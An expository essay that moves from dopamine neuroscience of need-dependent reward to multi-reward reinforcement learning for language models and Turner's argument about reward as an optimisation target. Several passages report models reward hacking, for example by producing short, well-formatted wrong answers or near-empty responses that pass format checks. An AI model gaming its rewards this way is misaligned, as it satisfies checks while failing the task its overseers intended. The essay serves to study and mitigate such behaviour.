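Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, observed this kind of change in mice. One tone meant that food was available and another meant water. The researchers imaged individual dopamine neurons through a small lens in the brain and measured the peak response to each tone, in standard deviations:

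| State of the mice | Neurons | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 84 | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| Thirsty | 69 | 0.62 | 2.02 |

The researchers then switched on hunger-promoting neurons in mice that had eaten freely. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.40 to 6.05, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly.

The relative value of rewards can also change before an animal has any experience of its new state. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugary juice and another extremely salty water, which they disliked. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. An ordinary learner would have avoided that lever until it had tasted the salt again and found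 it rewarding.

Millidge and colleagues explain this with a model in which the animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, using a separate prediction error for each. It weights these values by its current needs only when it evaluates a situation:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

V₁ might be the expected amount of food and m₁ the current level of hunger. Drive theory combines the needs in the reward, whereas this model combines them in the values, so a change in need alters the total immediately.

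Planning could also explain the result of the salt experiment. An animal would approach the lever if it could predict what the lever would bring and work out how good that would be now. Millidge and colleagues reply that such planning takes a lot of computation and probably relies on the cortex, yet fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

Like other weighted sums, the model's sum of separate values is exact for a fixed policy, but an animal whose needs change may need a different policy, as in Mahajan and Seymour's task with two juices. Animals also don't seem to learn equally about every reward at all times. In one experiment that Millidge and colleagues cite, researchers trained animals with a cue that predicted food while the animals were full. In later tests, the animals' dopamine neurons responded to the food but not to the cue, as if the animals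 had never learned the link. Millidge and colleagues therefore add a version in which need also scales the prediction error, so the animal learns faster about whatever it lacks.

### Dopamine signals that differ

If all dopamine neurons broadcast the same error, they should respond alike. How alike they look depends partly on which neurons researchers study. For example, *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* used a response to unexpected reward as one criterion for including a neuron. That is reasonable in a study of how the error relates to value, but such a sample cannot show how many dopamine neurons do something else.

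In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine release in four brain regions at once in seven mice. The mice learned that a tone predicted water. The researchers then sometimes gave water without the tone, withheld water after the tone, or delivered a puff of air.

In two regions of the mouse striatum, dopamine rose more for unexpected than for expected water and fell when expected water did not arrive. In the amygdala and prefrontal cortex, dopamine rose when expected water did not arrive, and its response to water did not differ significantly depending on whether the water was expected. An air puff raised dopamine in all four regions, even though the mice licked less in anticipation of water after a trial in which a puff had replaced it.

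Bouchard and colleagues fitted each region's response as a weighted sum of the reward error and the physical strength of the stimulus. The reward error had more weight in the striatum, and physical strength had more in the other two regions. This explains the response to the air puff, but they had to assume that a puff is a stronger stimulus than a drop of water. Their method measures the total dopamine in a region, so it cannot show whether individual neurons differ.

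In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) recorded individual dopamine neurons in thirsty mice that were given water for five minutes. About 22% of the neurons responded while the mice were licking. A second wave of responses, in 39% of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the mice started to drink, when the bottle was gone and water was reaching the blood. When the researchers put water or liquid food directly into the stomach, a neuron's response to one did not predict its response to the other.

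These late signals affect learning. The mice normally learned to prefer whichever of two fluids rehydrated them better, but they didn't if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that animals judge a drink's effect from its taste, and signals like these could help keep those judgements accurate.

Neurons seem to distinguish much less between food and water when responding to cues. In the study with tones, 72% of neurons in hungry mice and 62% in thirsty mice responded to both the food tone and the water tone. Most of the neurons therefore carried a shared signal whose size depended on need, as expected if food and water are valued on a common scale and their relative values change with need.

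### Several errors or several rewards?

Differences between dopamine neurons might reflect different predictions about the same reward, or predictions about something other than reward, so the differences alone do not show that the brain uses a vector reward.

The reward-bases model involves a vector reward and predicts that some neurons will favour one type of reward. Millidge and colleagues tested this on the only suitable published data they knew of, which came from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. The monkey saw pictures that indicated how much juice or banana was coming. For 7 of the 19 neurons, the response depended on the type of reward as well as its value. When the researchers shuffled the reward types 1,000 times, they never found as many as 7 such neurons.

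The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest amounts of juice and banana. If the neurons all signalled a single error, those that responded strongly to the picture predicting one of these rewards should have responded strongly to the picture predicting the other, but the correlation between the two responses was close to zero. Two neurons fired well below their resting rates when the picture predicted the most banana.

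Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of rewards, and few responded to only one type. Millidge and colleagues show in a simulation that mixed signals are enough to learn the separate values. But the sample is small and comes from one animal, and the mouse results partly support a single shared signal. Mouse neurons that responded strongly to the food tone also tended to respond strongly to the water tone. That tendency explained only 25 to 30% of the variation. The rest may reflect some specialisation, measurement noise, or both.

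Another explanation, the feature-specific error model, needs only one reward. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes this model as one in which different neurons calculate reward errors from different subsets of the animal's inputs. Suppose an animal expects a reward of 10, with a light contributing 6 to that prediction and its position near the feeder contributing 4. If the light goes out, a neuron with mainly visual inputs will show a large drop, while one with mainly spatial inputs will show none. Their errors differ even though both neurons are predicting the same scalar reward.

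This could also explain some of the monkey results, since different pictures stood for banana and juice. Millidge and colleagues checked for this by fitting a model in which each neuron had its own response to each picture. That model was a less parsimonious description of the data than their model of value and reward type. A better test would use several pictures for the same reward, to see whether a neuron's preference followed the picture or the reward.

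Some dopamine error signals do not seem to concern the amount of reward. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more when a reward unexpectedly changed flavour, as well as when it grew (*Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*). Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before any reward was involved (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*). Such signals could help an animal learn which events tend to follow others, which is useful for planning but doesn't make the neutral cue a goal.

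Researchers disagree about how much of the classic account to keep. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes the reward error as a rather stereotyped response that varies between neurons in only one respect, and finds most of the diversity in slower activity related to behaviour. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the classic account significantly or to abandon it, and they regard learning without any reward as one of the strongest challenges to it.

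### Inborn circuits as teachers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a broader theory in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes build the steering circuits to do specific jobs, while the learning circuits start without useful knowledge and acquire it during life.

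In this theory, the steering circuits send the learning circuits a reward, which trains the animal's overall judgement of whether a plan is good. They also send many narrower signals, each training a separate predictor. For example, when someone bites into a lemon, inborn circuits make the mouth water. A signal that this has happened trains a predictor of salivation, so that later the sight of a lemon is enough to make the mouth water. The steering circuits use these predictions to control bodily reactions and to help determine the next reward.

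In Byrnes's account, the brain has many teaching signals but one main reward. The narrower signals show what a predictor should have produced, while the reward shows only how well things went. An agent could therefore have a scalar reward and still learn from many separate signals.

Parts of this theory have good support. Pavlov's experiments showed that animals learn to salivate at a cue for food. The study with tones showed that inborn hunger circuits in the hypothalamus alter dopamine responses. Grove and colleagues found that silencing certain cells in the hypothalamus blocked the dopamine response to water in the stomach.

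The sharp division between learned and inborn regions is more speculative, as is the idea that each predictor has its own teaching signal. Byrnes suggests that some dopamine neurons carry these narrower signals. The unusual dopamine responses in the amygdala fit this suggestion, but Bouchard and colleagues can explain them by the physical strength of the stimulus. Byrnes also expects inborn circuits to produce social motives such as compassion, but nobody has yet identified a complete circuit that does this.

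### A separate memory for danger

Psychologists distinguish two ways that learning affects behaviour. In instrumental learning, an animal learns which actions bring good results. In Pavlovian learning, it learns what a cue predicts, and the cue then triggers an inborn reaction, such as drawing back. This reaction can occur even when it doesn't help.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, modelled an agent with both systems. The instrumental system learns from a scalar reward that combines gains and pain. The Pavlovian system learns only from pain and pushes the agent to withdraw. The agent scores each action with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

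score = (1 − ω) × instrumental value + ω × Pavlovian push to withdraw

In one simulated maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1. The right arm held a reward of 1, but reaching it caused at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better. An agent without the Pavlovian system visited the two arms about equally often. A stronger Pavlovian influence made the agent favour the left arm, so it suffered less pain but missed the larger reward.

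In a larger grid, an agent with ω fixed at 0.5 suffered less pain than one with ω at 0.1, but took more steps to learn. An agent with ω at 0.9 did badly on both measures because fear kept it from finding the goal. The researchers then let ω rise and fall with the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, making it cautious when the world was unfamiliar and bolder as it learned. This agent was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

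They also tested 28 people in virtual reality, who had to touch or withdraw from jellyfish to avoid painful shocks. Direct measures of the participants' choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant change in bias, but a model with a flexible ω fit their behaviour better than one with a fixed ω. However, uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so other changes over time, such as growing familiarity with the task, might also have contributed.

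Mahajan and colleagues do not argue that a separate fear system is necessary, and they acknowledge that an instrumental system more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly. In the maze, for instance, doubling the penalty for pain in a single reward could produce the same preference for the left arm. The more distinctive advantage of the separate system is that later rewards cannot erase its memory of danger.

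Such a memory can also do harm. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that people with chronic pain may keep avoiding movement and so never discover that it has become safe. In the thesis *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) therefore seeks a better way for dopamine to combine several values.

Engineers have begun to use this idea. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated agents with a Pavlovian system that used radio signals as cues, a habit learner and a planner. The paper reports that these agents learned faster and explored more safely than agents using standard methods.

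### From animals to artificial agents

Vamplew and colleagues use animals as evidence for vector rewards. They argue that if such rewards are better, evolution should have produced them. Animals do pursue food, water, sex and social contact without any one being the primary goal. They also argue that hunger and pain could not share one reward signal, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

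That last step is doubtful, since Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula combines needs of very different urgency into one number. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that evolution optimises for a single objective, reproductive fitness. Someone who favours scalar reward could reply that evolution produced all these signals by optimising for that one objective, and that a sufficiently capable artificial learner might develop its own.

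Brains also work under constraints that many artificial agents do not share. An animal has one life, so it needs some protection from dangers it has not yet met. It has to respond to a drink long before the water reaches its blood. An artificial agent can die thousands of times in a simulation, and its designer can often measure an outcome directly.

Animals show that a learner with many internal signals can work and can adjust to needs it has never felt before. To show that an artificial agent needs those signals, researchers would have to compare it with an otherwise identical agent that learns from a single reward. Engineers can build both agents for this comparison, which neuroscientists cannot do with animals.

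## What happens when a language model is trained on several rewards at once?

Engineers have made this kind of comparison with language models by training copies of one model on the same scores and changing only how they combine the scores. The scores might cover whether an answer is correct, follows a required format and is short enough. Simple programs can check all three, and reward models can score qualities that are harder to define, such as helpfulness.

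The usual approach is to add up the scores and train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works like this:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often between 4 and 32.
2. The training program scores each response on every criterion and adds the scores into a total.
3. It converts each total into an advantage by comparing it with the other totals in the group.
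4. It updates the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The formula for the third step is

advantage = (total for this response − average total in the group) / standard deviation of the totals in the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the totals vary, so dividing by it puts all prompts on a similar scale. PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the reward to expect for a response, whereas GRPO uses the group average. In standard GRPO, every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets the same advantage.

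### Different scores, same advantage

This formula can discard useful information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each response totals 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the differences from the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. When one response earns neither reward, the other therefore gets the same credit whether it earns one or both.

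Their alternative, GDPO, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from growing as engineers add rewards. Before that step, the advantages are:

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
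| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GDPO still treats the first and last rows alike, which seems reasonable because in both cases the responses tie on one reward and differ on the other.

Liu and colleagues first tested the two methods on tool calling, where a model must choose the right software functions and fill in their inputs. One reward scored the correctness of the calls from −3 to 3. The other was 1 if the response had the required format and 0 if not. The table shows averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba.

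| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO was also ahead on a model twice the size, by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The third row complicates the explanation. Removing the division restores the distinction in the two-response example, since totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. Yet the model trained this way never learned the format. GDPO may have helped mainly by putting the rewards on the same scale. The correctness reward spans six points and the format reward spans one, so correctness can easily dominate a plain sum.

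In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult school competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29.8% of answers right before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. So GDPO's advantage here was mostly that the model lost less accuracy as its responses got shorter. On easier tests the methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate with larger models.

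### Why changing a weight often fails

With either method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the easier goal first. Within about 100 steps, nearly all its responses were short enough, but fewer were correct. An engineer who cares more about correctness might give length a lower weight.

Liu and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to the two goals differing in difficulty.

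GRPO's formula can also cancel a weight. In a group where every answer is wrong, only the length reward differs between responses. Multiplying that reward by 0.25 shrinks the reward differences and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change.

Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. A response earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct answer both score 1. Under the conditional rule, wrong answers score 0, long correct answers 1 and short correct answers 2. These are the AIME results for the larger model:

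| Training | Length reward | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | For any short response | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | For any short response | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Switching to GDPO and making the reward conditional each raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points, and only the two together beat the untrained model. With the conditional reward, changing the weights also had more predictable effects. As Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong responses rose steadily.

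The conditional rule is an ordinary scalar reward that puts correctness first and uses length only to rank correct answers, so the original problem was partly a poor choice of scalar. But someone still had to measure correctness and length separately to write the better rule.

In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem when training models that can produce several tokens at once. They rewarded accuracy and speed, and normalised the two rewards separately, as in GDPO. If every response to a prompt was wrong, speed alone would determine which ones the training encouraged, so they discarded such prompts.

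### A rising total and falling accuracy

A model trained on several rewards can quickly learn to earn the easy ones at the expense of a harder one. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had shifted to short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which each scored 2.

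They call this reward hacking even though none of the three rewards was faulty. The model doesn't have to seek reward for this to happen, since each update just makes higher-scoring responses more common.

A correct answer that met the other two criteria would have scored 3, so solving the problem still raised the total reward. But GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, which here was eight responses. If all the problems were equally hard, a fall in accuracy from 0.258 to 0.090 would raise the share of groups with no correct answer from about 9% to 47%. In those groups, the accuracy reward has no effect.

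To address this, Yuan and colleagues keep changing the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average score is behind the others, if its scores vary a lot or if it has stopped improving. The program multiplies these three factors and rescales the weights so that they average 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three mathematics tests and scored from 0 to 100.

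| Training with GRPO | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Fixed weights left the model much worse at mathematics than it had been before training, but they produced higher format and length scores than adaptive weights, and a higher overall average. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need more reasoning, so the model more often reached its 3,000-token limit before completing the required format. Adaptive weighting is better here only if accuracy matters most. It probably does to anyone who wants the problems solved, but in that case equal weights were a poor description of the goal.

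Fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for length and formatting gave an accuracy of only 45.9. Under these weights, a wrong answer that is short and well formatted scores 1.5, the same as a correct answer that is long and badly formatted. A heavier weight on accuracy or a conditional reward would have been a stronger baseline, but the main comparisons include neither.

The collapse also depended heavily on GRPO. With fixed equal weights, accuracy was 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO. Adaptive weights raised these to 57.2 and 57.8, much smaller gains than under GRPO.

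The benefit also varied by task. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer questions with citations, adaptive weights raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. On open-ended requests, where a reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, their average rose only from 81.0 to 81.6. Those three scores tend to improve together, so there was little imbalance to correct.

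### Assigning rewards to particular words

GDPO and adaptive weighting both give every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a model writes a database query that has the right format and runs without error, but uses "≥" where it should use ">". The credit for format and the penalty for the wrong result then apply equally to every token, including the one incorrect symbol.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, direct each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. Every checking program relies on some information, such as the required format, a database error message or a reference query. Their method works as follows:

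1. Add the information for all the rewards to the prompt, and record the model's predictions at each position in the response it has already written.
2. Remove the information for one reward and record the predictions again.
3. Treat the tokens whose predictions changed most as the most relevant to that reward.
4. Spread half of the reward's advantage evenly over the response and the other half in proportion to relevance.

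A token with three times the average relevance to a reward therefore gets twice the usual advantage from it, and a token with no relevance gets half. The training program then adds up each token's advantages from all the rewards.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9% accuracy on database queries when trained with GRPO, 71.6% with GDPO and 73.2% with the new method. When Zhai and colleagues kept the same token weights but shuffled their positions, accuracy fell to 71.0%. This is good evidence that the gain came from matching rewards to the right tokens.

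The method helped most when there were many rewards. In one task, each prompt included 5 to 13 instructions, each with its own reward. On a test with unfamiliar instructions, accuracy was 2.4 points higher than with GDPO for one model and 3.2 points for another. For tool calling, which has two rewards, the final results were close, but the model learned much faster. After ten steps, it produced the right format 97% of the time, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO.

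Each training step took 10 to 20% longer than with GDPO. The method also can't tie a reward for length to particular tokens, because no single token makes a response too long.

### When rewards overlap

When two rewards rise and fall together, adding them counts the shared part twice. For example, if a response earns the format reward only when its answer is correct, correctness may have more influence than its assigned weight alone would give it.

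Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tested a correction that converts the rewards into uncorrelated components before applying the weights. They show that this can reverse the effect of a reward. Suppose the two weights are a and b, with a larger than b. The less important reward gets a negative weight if the correlation between the rewards is greater than

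2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the correction makes the format weight negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. In a run on school mathematics problems, only correct answers could receive the format reward, and the correlation began at about 0.98. At that level, the correction changes the weights to 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, so a correct answer without the required format gets a higher advantage than a correct answer with it.

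Between steps 10 and 500, the model's average format reward fell from 0.666 to 0.132, while its accuracy improved. The model could easily abandon the format because the checking program would accept the last number in a response as the answer.

The conditional reward that Liu and colleagues recommend caused the reversal, so the two remedies can interfere with each other. Olaleye and colleagues advise against applying the correction to near-duplicate rewards.

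In tool calling, the correction raised the training reward by nearly 4% over GDPO when there were three or four rewards, but it did not improve accuracy on new prompts. With four rewards, accuracy was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's on a scale from 0 to 1. The same tests also weaken the case for GDPO. On new prompts, plain GRPO did slightly better than GDPO with two rewards (0.479 against 0.474) and matched or exceeded it with four, though GDPO was ahead with three (0.446 against 0.397). Olaleye and colleagues used a small model, a different test and much smaller batches than Liu and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

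*CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a safer way to account for correlation. It keeps GRPO's total reward and changes only the number that the advantage formula divides by. This affects the size of the updates, but responses with higher totals still get higher advantages within their group.

### Do richer reward models resist reward hacking?

Adding more criteria doesn't help if all of them miss the same flaw. *LIFT* (2026) describes a model whose reward came from a program that checked only whether responses followed instructions about form, such as nesting quotation marks, and not whether they answered the question. Over 390 steps, the median response shrank from 114 words to 18, and some responses that earned the full reward were little more than numbers and quotation marks. With a different reward, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

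For open-ended requests, engineers usually rely on a reward model, which can have similar gaps. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so it also can't represent circular preferences like the diner's. Such preferences can arise when people disagree.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model that compares responses on three dimensions, each of which allows circular preferences. The model learns these dimensions from people's choices, and they correspond roughly to helpfulness against wordiness, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. For each prompt, the language model writes eight responses, and the program calculates how well each one does against the others on each dimension. It normalises the results within each dimension, then adds them with weights that depend on the prompt.

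A controller also checks for signs of reward hacking by tracking how much of the variation between responses lies on each dimension. If these shares move too far from their starting values, the controller gives less weight to any dimension whose share has grown and strengthens the penalty for departing from the original model.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and compared its responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as the judge. Llama's length-adjusted win rate was 56.51%, compared with 41.92% when it was trained with an ordinary scalar reward model and GRPO. The new method also produced responses about 15% shorter and did better on three other tests.

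With only one dimension, the win rate was 44.21%, so most of the gain came from increasing the number of dimensions from one to three. But the one-dimension run also lacks the controller's effect, because it has no balance to monitor. Subtracting the 3.67 points that the controller added at this stage of training leaves a gain of between 8 and 9 points from the extra dimensions.

The extra dimensions alone did not prevent reward hacking. Without the controller, the win rate declined as training continued, much as it did with the scalar reward model. By the fifth pass through the training prompts, the win rate was 8.65 points higher with the controller than without it. The dimensions still had to be kept separate, because otherwise the controller could not detect when one began to dominate.

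Umer and colleagues also prove that their method rejects a policy that exploits one dimension if the policy's weighted losses on the other dimensions outweigh its gain on that one. A scalar reward that added the same three scores with the same weights would also reject the policy, so the proof doesn't show that a vector is necessary. The experiments are better evidence, but they use one language model, one set of human preferences and an automated judge.

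Another approach is to combine several reward models in an ensemble. The models are all meant to measure the same thing, unlike the parts of a vector reward, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested how often different reward models agreed with human preferences that were not in their training data. A single model agreed 68.8% of the time and an ensemble 69.9%.

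The paper's own reward model reached 74.2%. It gives a response positive scores on many learned factors, with most scores close to zero, and adds the scores into one reward. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for this one. So a single reward model with more internal structure did better than several ordinary ones.

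Ensembles of reward models fail when their members make the same mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors cancel out on average, training on their combined reward approaches the best result as the ensemble grows. Halving the gap to that result takes about four times as many members. If the members share a bias, a larger ensemble only reproduces it more reliably. Shared errors are likely because members often start from the same base model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that combining the members cautiously can greatly reduce reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

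Averaging the verdicts of models from different developers may not prevent a model from earning more reward while getting worse at its task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four models, one of which was the model being trained. That model's accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then fell while the average verdict kept rising.

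Constraints can target a particular kind of hacking. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start with a model that has learned to exploit its reward. They infer what reward would explain the change in its behaviour, break that reward into features, and use known examples of hacking to identify the features responsible. They then retrain the model on the remaining features while limiting the contribution of the hacking features, typically to 10 to 20% of its original level. A Lagrange multiplier automatically adjusts the penalty that enforces this limit, as in the constrained learning of food and water.

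The inferred rewards correlated with the originals at 0.89 or higher, and the features identified hacked responses with over 90% precision. Beigi and colleagues report that this method and three related ones significantly reduced hacking while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. But the method needs examples of the hacking, so it can't limit a kind nobody has noticed.

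Developers can also limit reward hacking without changing the reward. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that a model's internal changes shift direction more when it is learning to exploit its reward. They restricted training on mathematics to directions typical of a clean run, which delayed the hacking and better preserved performance.

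### One number per update

Nearly all these methods still combine the signals into one number before updating the model. GRPO adds the rewards, GDPO adds the advantages, and General Preference Reinforcement Learning adds the results from its three dimensions. Zhai and colleagues' method calculates a different sum for each token, but each token gets one number.

Olaleye and colleagues show what this means for GDPO. If the averages and standard deviations are treated as constants, GDPO is equivalent to training on an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards. The weight of each reward on a given prompt is

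weight = the engineer's chosen weight / standard deviation of that reward within the group

If the chosen weight is 1, a reward with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a weight of 10. So at any moment GDPO trains the model on a scalar reward, but the weights differ between prompts and change as the model learns. This can be a disadvantage when, for example, a group's responses differ only slightly in length, because GDPO magnifies those differences even if they don't matter.

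Some methods combine rewards using rules other than a sum. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) describes one that leaves out responses that get a positive advantage from some rewards and a negative one from others. Another method uses a smooth version of the minimum, so a response's weakest score counts most, much like the max-min rule for food and water. These rules can favour balanced responses in ways a weighted sum cannot, although each still produces one number.

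The same paper mentions a method that keeps the rewards separate for longer by training a different teacher model on each reward, then merging the teachers' abilities into a single model. The trade-off between the rewards then depends on how engineers merge the teachers.

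## Does the form of the reward settle what an agent comes to want?

Training affects a language model only by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, however engineers combine the rewards. The finished model's goals depend on those parameters. Training a model to increase a reward therefore does not necessarily make it pursue the reward itself or give it one simple goal, even if the reward is a single number.

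### One number and billions of changes

GRPO and PPO both build on a basic rule called the policy gradient:

change in each parameter = α × advantage × gradient for that parameter

Here α sets the size of the step. The gradient measures how much a small increase in the parameter would raise the log probability of the response the model just gave. A model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion of these gradients, and the same advantage multiplies all of them. An advantage of 2 doubles every change, and one of −1 reverses it.

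Apart from this scaling, the response and the network that produced it determine everything about the change. Suppose a model gives a worried patient an answer that is correct, kind and careful about what is uncertain. A single reward can strengthen the parts of the network that contributed to all three qualities. Over thousands of varied prompts, training with one number per response can build a disposition that combines many qualities.

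OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning can give a model good dispositions that carry over to new situations. Its researchers wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure, then trained a model on a small number of them. The model did better than a baseline that used the same amount of compute on most of more than 50 separate benchmarks.

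### What a pass or a fail leaves open

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per episode, which is what you learn from a fair coin flip. If the model passes with probability p, the average is

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward given once per episode carries an average of 1 bit of information when the probability of success is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when it is 0.1 and only 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. A million episodes therefore supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, to a network with billions of parameters. Most of the detail in what the model learns has to come from its earlier training, its prompts and its own responses.

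Separate rewards can carry more information than their sum. Two independent pass-or-fail rewards with even odds carry 2 bits, while their sum carries 1.5, because a total of 1 doesn't show which test the model passed. But a single reward with more levels can also carry more, up to about 3.5 bits for a score from 0 to 10.

Extra information about the result may still leave its cause unclear. On the beach where every small grey object is a round pebble, suppose the pebble collector's decisions depend on a score:

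score = w₁ × roundness + w₂ × greyness

The chance that the agent picks up an object is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The weights on roundness (w₁) and greyness (w₂) both start at 0, so the chance is 50%. The agent's camera registers a pebble's roundness as 1 and its greyness as 3, because colour is easier to see than shape. The agent picks up one pebble and gets an advantage of 1. With α at 1, the policy-gradient rule adds 0.5 to w₁ and 1.5 to w₂. The agent would now pick up a grey square of plastic 99% of the time, but a round white pebble only 62% of the time.

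The reward in this example was accurate, since the agent did collect a round pebble. A second reward for handling pebbles gently would also have strengthened the attraction to grey. The agent needed to encounter white pebbles and grey litter, which would have let the original reward teach it the difference between pebbles and grey things.

The same kind of error occurs in experiments. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents' behaviour generalises, much as greyness does for the pebble collector.

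### Turner's argument and the replies

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes the common assumption that a capable enough agent trained on reward will want reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Such an agent, trained with rewards for eating pizza, would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward some other way.

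Turner argues that training does not automatically produce an agent that wants reward. Under the policy-gradient rule, reward strengthens whatever led to it. If an agent is rewarded after going to a table because it recognised pizza there, the update strengthens its tendency to go to pizza. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent already had them and they contributed to its success.

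In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO that do not plan with a model of the world. Critics reply that this leaves out the agents that matter most. AlphaZero searches for moves that lead to positions with a high estimated return, and people plan too. This is a fair limit on the argument, but a planner still relies on learned estimates, which might attach value to the pizza instead of the reward.

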